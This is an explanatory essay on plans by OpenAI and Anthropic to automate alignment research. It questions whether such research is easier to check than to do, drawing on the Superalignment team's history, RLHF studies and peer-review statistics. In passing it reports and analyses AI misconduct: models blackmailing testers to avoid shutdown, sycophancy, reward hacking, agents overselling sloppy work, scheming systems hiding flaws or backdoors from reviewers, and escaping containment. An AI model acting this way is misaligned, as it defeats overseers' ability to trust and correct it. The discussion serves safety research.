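# Plans to automate alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the assumption that research is easier to check than to do

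## What is an automated alignment researcher, and what must be true for the plan to work?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets this research with little human help. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Anthropic now pursues a similar plan.

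The main appeal of automating alignment research is that it would supply more labour. Few people do this research and training more takes years, whereas a developer with a capable AI researcher can get more of its labour by buying more chips. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still has to wait for people. But more research helps only if someone can tell whether it is right. The plan therefore depends on the verification premise, which is that alignment research is easier to check than to produce, so people can safely use research done by AI.

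### What the work consists of

Much alignment research looks like ordinary machine learning. For example, some AI models from early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Anthropic wrote new training examples and practice prompts aimed at this behaviour, retrained their models, and measured again. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and later joined Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the behaviour fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This kind of experiment consists of guessing which data will help, writing the code, running it and reading the results.

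Designing a test for deception takes more judgement. In the method Leike describes, one AI system (the auditor) receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. Another AI system then grades the transcript. The designer has to pick the scenarios, decide what counts as deception, and keep the model from recognising the test, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

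Alignment research also involves arguing about what a result means for a future model. If a model passes every honesty test its developers can think of, they still have to work out whether that tells them anything about its successor, which will be more capable and perhaps better at spotting tests. Nobody can settle this by putting the successor where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to work from stand-ins: honesty tests, readings of a model's internal states, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how much these stand-ins reveal about the successor.

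Leike drew a similar distinction in a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected the AI industry to automate implementing and running experiments anyway. He saw the alignment team's job as automating the decisions about which experiments to run and what to do after a result comes in. He wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the remaining human work limits the speedup. If people still have to do one hour of work in every hundred, output can grow at most a hundredfold, even if the AI's share takes almost no time.

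### Training on human feedback

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) directly optimizes only the score. If raters can tell good answers from bad ones, the three mostly move together and the model improves. If confident rhetoric persuades raters, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the finished model argues more persuasively for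 answers that may be wrong. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, approval of the programs rose by about 14 percentage points while their correctness barely changed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this result. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The study is therefore weak evidence for the effect, and it is best not to rely on its numbers.

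On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal. User approval was a poor guide to quality here, even though the fault was easy to see once people looked for it. Faults in a long piece of research may not be easy to see at all. There would also be far more research to check. Leike told Filan that RLHF presupposes people who understand in detail what the system is doing, and that nobody could look through the output of the equivalent of millions of researchers.

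The proposed remedy is usually called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI, often with AI assistance, on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In debate, AI systems argue over a question and a person judges the argument. Other methods split a hard question into parts that a person can judge, then combine the answers. It is an open question how difficult a task these methods can handle. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could assess new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided, though he thinks it much easier to assess alignment research at the level of top human experts. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote that, as of October 2026, they knew of no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

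### The plan as an argument

Versions of the plan differ in detail, but most of them share this skeleton:

1. Developers can build an AI system about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers. *Depends partly on checking*, because developers improve a system at a task by telling its good attempts from its bad ones.
2. They can make that system trustworthy enough for this job. *Depends on checking*: they need evidence that the system is not deceiving them or quietly doing poor work.
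3. People, with AI help where they need it, can tell which of its research to rely on. *This step is the checking.*
4. Research that passes is good enough to align a somewhat more capable successor, and to show that the successor is aligned. *Depends on checking*, both of the method and of the evidence that it worked.
5. The successor becomes the next researcher, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the systems are far more capable than people. *Depends on checking that keeps up* as the work gets harder to follow.

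The first two steps are less demanding than they might seem. The researcher need not be a superintelligence, and it only has to be trustworthy enough for this job, not in every setting. In 2023 Leike described giving it small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. Developers could also accept a clumsier, less capable system in exchange for more confidence in it, because an in-house researcher does not have to win customers from a rival's product. They would have to rule out a researcher that lies to them, or one able and inclined to copy itself out of the company's computers. Filan raised the worry that a system creative enough to solve alignment, and well versed in how AI goes wrong, might already be dangerous. Leike answered that nobody knows whether the skills needed for alignment research or the dangerous ones will arrive first, and that developers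 can measure both as they go.

Bowkis and colleagues write the repeating part more formally. Agent *N* and its human colleagues do research on Agent *N*+1. The end product is an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate from all the evidence of how likely it is that the next system is safe in the relevant sense. In their version this is

P(Agent *N*+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, and the estimate itself is sound, the developers put Agent *N*+1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent *N*+2. Two conditions hold the chain together. Agent 0 must not be scheming, and each step up in capability must be small enough for the current agent and its colleagues to handle. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover one more thing: whether anyone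 will be able to judge *that* agent's research well enough to repeat the exercise.

Each assessment in a chain like this must be very reliable. If each had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of ten in a row being right would be about 82%. Real errors would probably not be independent, so the figure is only an illustration.

### Three strengths of the verification premise

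In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike stated the premise as "evaluation is easier than generation" and said he thought it was true of alignment research, among other tasks. "Easier" can mean several things, and for the plan to work, evaluation must be easier in more than the most natural sense.

"Easier to check than to do" can mean that checking takes fewer expert hours than doing. If people check everything, and checking takes a tenth as long as the work would have taken them, the plan can speed research up by at most ten times. A thousandfold gain would need much faster checks, checks on only a sample, or AI systems that do most of the checking, which would themselves need checking. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to be the first problem, because AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece of it is beyond an expert's understanding.

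The plan also depends on the stronger claim that checking catches the errors that matter. Finding several mistakes in the plotting code is not enough if the reviewer misses a flaw that reverses the conclusion.

The strongest claim is that checking still catches those errors when the producer has been trained to win approval or is more capable than the checker. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose review process reliably finds an employee's honest bugs but would not find bugs the employee had hidden on purpose. The process works as long as the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. People routinely rely on this sort of background knowledge when they judge a colleague's research, and they have less of it about an AI system. The producer's ability also affects how strong the evidence is. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because few people could invent such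 a detailed and consistent story, but the same story from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

Checking research can take much less work than doing it and still miss an error that undermines the result. Suppose an AI agent builds a test for deception that would have taken a person forty hours. A reviewer spends two hours reading the code, rerunning it and confirming the statistics, and finds nothing wrong. But the reviewer has missed that the agent named the file `scheming_test.py`, and that the model under test can see the name. The name strongly suggests that the situation is a test, so good behaviour in it is poor evidence about behaviour anywhere else. Bowkis and colleagues give the file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

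If the developer keeps training the agent on this reviewer's verdicts, bugs that the reviewer notices will become rare because they lower the agent's reward. Leaks that the reviewer never looks for will remain because they don't affect its reward. The agent's work will then get better reviews even though its tests haven't improved. This can happen without the agent having a hidden plan, as long as training rewards whatever gets past the reviewer. Something like this may already be happening. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell their work and make sloppy or incomplete output look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

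### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How well checking works depends heavily on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or raising a benchmark score, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper implies or which of two projects is more promising, have no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

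Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for doing so. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks that people also misjudge systematically, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

Of the three kinds of work described earlier, the training experiment is the closest to crisp, because researchers can measure whether the rate of blackmail falls in a fixed set of scenarios. The argument about a future model is almost entirely fuzzy. The deception test is a mixture, and probably the most typical of the three. It is easy to check whether its code runs, but somebody had to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues think that much of the work that looks crisp from outside involves small judgement calls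 like these. They also think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research on making AI more capable, where a team can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again.

Leike is less worried about the fuzzy part. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that several areas of alignment research already have usable scores, and that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. He may well be right about the time, but every later round of the plan would depend on deciding whether the evidence is good enough to put the next system to work, which might take only an afternoon.

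## What did OpenAI set out to build in 2022 and 2023, and why did the team end?

### A minimal viable product for alignment

OpenAI published an early version of the plan in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and eventually training AI to do alignment research.

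They did not expect human feedback to be enough, because people would struggle to find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper. AI assistants might help people find more of them. OpenAI had already trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws. But summaries are fairly easy to judge, and in a December 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wondered whether the evaluators had simply not been very careful.

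The idea of automating alignment research came from doubt that people could solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The three researchers knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one was probably very difficult. Their more modest aim was to build an AI system that could make alignment progress faster and better than people can. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing its research, which the three believed was substantially easier than producing it. Leike called such a system a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

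The system could be quite limited. Leike wrote that it would not need an internet connection, a lasting memory or goals of its own, and that it could be worse than people at most things outside alignment research. It could even leave some flaws in a proposal unmentioned, as long as people had another way to find them. People would have to distrust its work anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. This rule guards against bad research, but it also limits the plan to what people can check, since they would have to discard even a correct solution to a hard problem if nobody could evaluate it.

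OpenAI listed several ways the approach could fail. An AI assistant might have subtle biases, and using it for evaluation could amplify them. Lessons from the models of 2022 might not apply to much more capable ones. Any system able to help might already be dangerous, a worry that Filan later raised too.

Another worry is that a system able to do alignment research could also do the research that makes AI more capable. Leike told Filan that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would still gain more, because far fewer people work on it. But that seems to depend on how companies divide their chips, because once AI systems do most of the work, a field's size depends mainly on its share of them. A company could leave alignment with the same small share as before, which is one reason OpenAI's next promise mattered so much.

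### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and it dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. The roughly human-level automated researcher was a step toward that goal. Leike told Filan that he wanted to know within two years which techniques could align this researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished within three. He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually working, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance of success at 15%, though that question included the four-year deadline.

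Leike told 80,000 Hours that the team's job was to make an AI researcher trustworthy enough to use for alignment. The team did not plan to make AI better at research in general, because he expected that to happen anyway. OpenAI divided the team's job into a training method, validation and stress tests.

The training method relied on scalable oversight, in which people judge the system's attempts with help from other AI systems. Some work would be too hard to judge even with help, so the team also wanted to understand generalisation, or how a model applies what it has learned to cases outside its training. Ideally, a model rewarded for honest work on tasks people can check would also work honestly on tasks they can't.

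Validation meant checking whether the trained system was aligned. Automated tools would do much of this, some by searching for situations where the system behaved badly and others by looking for signs of problems in its internal workings. Leike wanted to keep these tests out of training, because a system trained on a test may learn only how to pass it.

Leike described an early tool of this kind to 80,000 Hours. For each of roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what the neuron responds to. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict when the neuron would be active. The explanations were not very good on average. Leike also worried that the score came from a model used in place of a human judge, and he doubted that optimising it would produce what he wanted.

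In the stress tests, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. Leike suggested training a model to pursue a harmless secret aim, such as running a Python function that does nothing, without getting caught. If every test failed to detect that model, the tests might also miss one with a dangerous aim.

People outside the team would have the final say on whether it had succeeded. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. Leike told Filan that outside auditors should double-check the work, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. OpenAI conceded in another footnote that future models might detect and undermine supervision during training. Good results in training would then reveal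 little about a model, and the developers would have to rely on the validation tests.

### How people would judge the researcher's work

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike imagined the automated researcher writing a paper on alignment. A person reading it could miss some of the flaws. Scientific reviewers miss flaws too, and some fake research has survived for decades. A misaligned system could also use the paper to promote a technique that would give it, or later systems, more power over people.

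Leike expected the system to work first on aligning the next model, while people looked at all of the results, published them and asked others what they thought. He did not expect OpenAI to ask the system how to align superintelligence and then follow its answer. His expectation that people would look at all of the results is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody could look through the output of millions of virtual researchers. In practice, AI tools would have to help decide which results people look at. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a single person might lose touch with a million AI workers, Leike replied that this was the problem the team was trying to solve.

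He did have a way to measure how well AI assistance works. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work, then show people either the original or the copy at random. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count how often people find it with and without an assistant. Nobody needs to know the perfect answer to the original task, which makes the method attractive for a field where experts disagree.

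A related test measures whether an assistant reports the problems it can detect. Researchers train one copy of a model to distinguish flawed work from sound work, and ask another copy to describe the flaws. If the first copy recognises 90 out of 100 flawed programs but the second describes the flaw in only 70, the difference of 20 is the discriminator-critique gap. A gap like this suggests that the model can detect problems it doesn't report. Leike reported in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the gap OpenAI had measured was surprisingly small, and that his team had since struggled to find a clear example of a large one. He found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

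Filan objected that an assistant might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. People using it could then train another assistant that is even better at sounding right. Leike agreed this was a valid concern and wanted to measure it, for example by training a deceptive model and testing whether people using assistants caught it.

These tests are useful, but they mostly cover flaws that a person or an AI system knew how to plant. Leike preferred to have AI plant them because the results would look more like the flaws AI produces in practice. The tests still leave out mistakes that neither people nor the model recognise. If a model does not detect the problem with naming a file `scheming_test.py`, it will not flag the name when trained as a discriminator or mention it as a critic, so the gap between the two would be zero.

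Another option is to let non-experts judge the work with AI help, then ask experts whether those judgments were right. Leike saw less promise in this for alignment research, where experts are few, expensive and sometimes wrong. In a preliminary trial at OpenAI, people who could not program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help but did not know what questions to ask. If that is typical, an assistant can add to what a checker knows about a subject, but the checker must already know something about it.

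### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Leike had hoped to avoid relying on generalisation to unfamiliar tasks, because it often works badly in neural networks and nobody understands it well. He told Filan that Sutskever kept asking what would be possible if people did understand it. The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), took up this question and studied what a capable model learns from a less capable teacher. People could not yet practise supervising AI much smarter than themselves, so a small model took their place as the teacher.

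For each task, the experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer new questions, and train a larger model on those answers, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Train the larger model separately on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

The main measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later study, gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

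PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student can beat its only teacher because a large model has already picked up much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines the same effect in terms of complementary knowledge. A student that begins at 60% accuracy might reach 75% with a teacher that is 70% accurate, because each has knowledge the other lacks.

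The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR after ordinary training on the teacher's answers | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the training through models of intermediate size |
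| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences: a gain of about 10–20% |

The paper's summary emphasized the language results, in which a student based on GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after learning from a GPT-2-level teacher. The third task is more relevant to alignment because it is the task a reward model performs in RLHF, and students recovered the least performance on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

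The method that helped on chess resembles the repeated step in the plan. A small model trained a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one still, and the last model did better than if the smallest had trained it directly. In early trials the same method helped only a little on the language questions and did not help with predicting preferences. This is some evidence that small steps can help, but not that they will help on the tasks that matter most for alignment.

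The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing its first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best point raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and about 5 on preferences. But the researchers could find that point only by using the correct answers, which nobody would have for research beyond human ability.

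Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it may copy human errors more easily than their student models copied a small model's errors. Second, the students were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included material close to the test questions. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. The experiments also did not include training a chatbot against the new reward models. Reward hacking typically appears during that step, so a reward model with a good PGR might still fail in use.

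The paper bears less on the assumption that research is easier to check than to do than its place in the plan might suggest. Scalable oversight tries to improve people's judgement, whereas Burns and colleagues asked how well a model can learn when that judgement stays poor. If their approach worked well enough, developers would need to do less checking during training. Developers would still need a way to find out whether it had worked, which Burns and colleagues could do in these experiments because they had the correct answers.

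### The end of the team

The team was supposed to have plenty of computing power for such experiments. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) put the reported value of OpenAI's secured computing capacity in the billions of dollars. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the promised 20% was a share of all the capacity OpenAI had or had ordered as of July 2023. It was for the problem as a whole, so other teams could use part of it. Even if OpenAI kept the promise in full, that amount would become a smaller share of its total capacity as the company grew. If capacity grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%.

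The team lasted about ten months. In November 2023, Sutskever and other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned a few days later, and Sutskever lost his board seat. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced within hours of each other that they were leaving. Sutskever did not complain publicly and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

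Leike explained his reasons in posts on X on May 17. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

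On May 21 Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never made clear whether the 20% applied to each year or to the four years together. These sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because work by other teams could also have counted towards the promise.

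This is fairly strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities. The plan needed OpenAI to keep giving chips to alignment even when its products could use them, and by these accounts it did not. Leike had worried about a similar conflict in 2023. He described to Filan a system that would earn the company a billion dollars a week if released, while the safety researchers were still unsure about it and kept asking for more time.

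The team's end is very weak evidence about the verification premise. It came more than a year before the first milestone on Leike's timetable. The team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it was not capable enough to help much, so there was hardly any AI-produced research for people to check. But the episode does suggest that, in practice, a company could check too little of the research even if checking it is much easier than doing it, because reviewers, AI assistants and validation tests all require money and chips.

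OpenAI put Schulman, who wrote the 2022 plan with two others, in charge of its alignment research. He left for Anthropic that August. Leike had joined Anthropic at the end of May to lead a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

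## Why did the planners think research is easier to check than to do?

Leike still held the premise that research is easier to check than to do when he moved to Anthropic. He argued for it most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay he wrote at OpenAI in December 2022. He thought researchers could save time by checking AI systems' research instead of doing it themselves, even if the systems were somewhat worse at it than people. He also argued that if checking is easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system that produces the work. He hoped this advantage would let people supervise harder and harder tasks.

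He conceded that his examples did not prove the premise for alignment research, though he thought they strongly supported it. They come from computer science, games, shopping, employment and peer review, and some resemble alignment research much more than others.

### Puzzles, games, phones and employees

Computer scientists have an exact version of the claim that checking is easier than doing. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One of these problems is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem in the class.

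Some alignment research could take the form of mathematical proofs. Leike imagined an AI system that writes the proofs and a separate program that checks every step. The program would reject a false proof, however clever or dishonest the system was. People would still have to judge whether they could learn anything useful about a real model from the theorem.

The comparison is also limited because many safety claims resemble the claim that a formula can't be true. A single solution proves that a formula can be true, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every formula that can't be. One such safety claim is that no prompt will make a model sabotage its successor. Anyone could check a prompt that refutes this claim, but a thousand prompts that fail to refute it don't prove it.

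Leike argued that spectators of a game can tell who is winning, and often who is playing well, without being able to play at that level themselves. This is partly because the rules define winning and there is a scoreboard. In chess, as Leike noted, it can be hard to say who is ahead. Judging whether a technique will keep a future model honest is like judging a chess position halfway through, except that nobody can safely play the game out to see. Leike also wrote that spectators can judge any game worth watching, but presumably people stop watching the games they can't follow, and nobody selected alignment problems for being easy to judge.

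Shoppers can choose a good smartphone without knowing how to build one, because they can try it or read reviews by people who have. Leike contrasted phones with nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits, or even the ingredients, that their makers claim. Buyers can't check those claims without expensive laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market. An alignment technique seems closer to a supplement. Its users can see that the model behaves well today, but they mostly want the technique to work in situations they haven't observed yet. If they have no good test for that, bad techniques could be adopted as readily as good ones.

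Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike argued that if these assessments carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped assessments would outcompete the rest. This is a reasonable argument that quick checks are worth having, but a much weaker one that they catch rare or deliberate failures. A company can promote the wrong person several times and still make a profit, and it can usually dismiss someone once the damage becomes visible. The plan to automate alignment research has less room for error, because one mistaken safety assessment could put a scheming system to work on the next assessment.

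### Twelve hours of peer review

Academic research is the closest comparison, and the only one for which Leike gave numbers. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours of work. Four reviewers who spend three hours each take 12 hours in total, roughly an eightieth of that time. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which Leike considered incredibly high.

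The 77% comes from an experiment at the 2021 conference, described in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues gave each of 882 papers to two committees without telling either committee about the other. The two disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%.

But the committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. On average they accepted 22.7%. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would both accept about 5% of the papers and both reject about 60%, for a total agreement of 64.9%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this:

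kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For the committees' 2021 decisions, it is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.35. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave a similar result.

| Decision | Papers judged twice | Average share chosen | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
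|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.35 |
| Oral or spotlight, 2021 | 882 | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |

Leike also cited 94% agreement on orals and spotlights, the categories for a committee's favorite papers. That agreement seems almost entirely due to chance. The two sets of committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these categories and had only 3 in common, so nearly all the agreement was on papers that neither set chose.

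He compared the 77% with the 70–80% agreement among people who rated AI answers for OpenAI. If those raters were picking the better of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.5. On that assumption, the raters agreed with each other more than the NeurIPS committees did, after correcting for chance.

Still, the reviewers did clearly better than chance in a small fraction of the time the research took. Many of their disagreements were fairly harmless. The organisers surveyed committee members about the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. The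 inconsistency is probably not limited to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees for ICLR, another large conference, and for 2021 found almost exactly the disagreement rate NeurIPS had measured.

Other disagreements bear more directly on whether research is easier to check than to do. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not report how often this happened, but it shows that a panel of experts can miss a serious error.

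Agreement also measures consistency, and committees can be consistently wrong. Suppose 100 papers all have the same subtle fault, such as test answers that leaked into the training data, and no reviewer thinks to look for it. Two committees could agree on every paper and miss the fault in all of them. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing where the errors are, which is why Leike liked the method of planting them.

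Leike concluded from the numbers only that the principle holds at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. An AI system trained to get papers into NeurIPS would learn what reviewers accept. Leike also wrote in the essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. If he is right, researchers probably agree less about the fuzzy parts of alignment research, on which the plan depends heavily, than NeurIPS reviewers agree about papers.

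### Would human research fail too?

Leike saw a problem with rejecting the premise. If alignment research were no easier to check than to do, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, because nobody else could tell whether the solution was any good. Every developer would have to find it independently. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people would just have to wait for everyone to have the same ideas, which struck him as weird.

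He is right that it is hard to believe nobody can check alignment research at all. Scientists convince each other, usually without repeating all the work. But they have time and independent critics. Outside researchers, for example, found the bugs in the study by Wen and colleagues. A developer using automated research might want to rely on a result within weeks to train the next model, and would have far more results to check.

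The plan also needs a stronger version of the premise than human research does, because reviewers of human research mostly have to catch honest mistakes by people about as capable as themselves. Someone can consistently believe that researchers can check each other's work but would fail to check an AI system's.

If the premise turned out to be false for human research, that would be a reason to worry about both approaches. Leike rightly called this possibility bad news, but that doesn't make it false.

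### The exceptions Leike named

Leike listed several tasks that are harder to check than to do. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog, or turning it into a hash (a short string of data computed from the file), is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the result that the original was a dog picture. When he repeated these examples in the 2023 talk, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because anyone can verify them but they are very hard to produce without a secret key. Cryptographers can build systems with either property, so it matters a great deal who holds the secret. If an AI system has hidden a flaw in its own research, the reviewer is at a disadvantage because only the system knows where to look.

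The exception that matters most for the plan is work designed to fool the checker. Leike warned that such work may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work, although he thought it might still be easier to evaluate than to produce. He mentioned AI systems that play Go far better than any person but lose to simple tricks. In his example for alignment research, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code carefully and miss the backdoor.

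Reviewers may also have to judge code without running it, because a program from an untrustworthy AI system might break out of the computer meant to contain it. Leike thought it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, a result related to the halting problem, as a reason to doubt that reviewing code is easier than writing it.

He also discussed a hypothetical AI system that can design a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain why the drug works. People would have to run trials, which would miss side effects that take years to appear. Even with an equally capable assistant, people would be no better at judging the drug than the system was at designing it. Leike would apply his usual rule and discard whatever people can't evaluate, but that works only if they notice that evidence is missing.

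### What AI critics could find

In the 2023 talk Leike sorted tasks into levels, according to how much AI help people need to judge them. People can reliably judge level-one tasks on their own, and level-two tasks with an assistant whose own work is at level one. A large program could be a level-two task if an assistant can point out its bugs and a person can confirm each one. Alignment research that passed a level-two check would have no flaws that a person could confirm when shown them. Leike thought this would get people very far, but he didn't know how they would tell which level a task was on. An AI system might detect that a task was beyond its trainers' ability to judge and act without regard to what they wanted.

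His main evidence that assistants help was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI study that produced the figure of 50% more flaws. In the study, people criticised short summaries, with or without eight comments from a model. Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw that the writer had tried to make hard to detect. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the comments and 27% without them. The writers considered about the same share of the criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so people with the comments were not just making more invalid criticisms.

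This was an improvement, but the task was easy, taking people around ten minutes at most, and even with help they missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people to compare summaries, but the improvements from model-written comments were small enough to be noise. They also warned that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, judging a proposal on climate change might require answering complex economic questions, which might depend on predictions about the climate.

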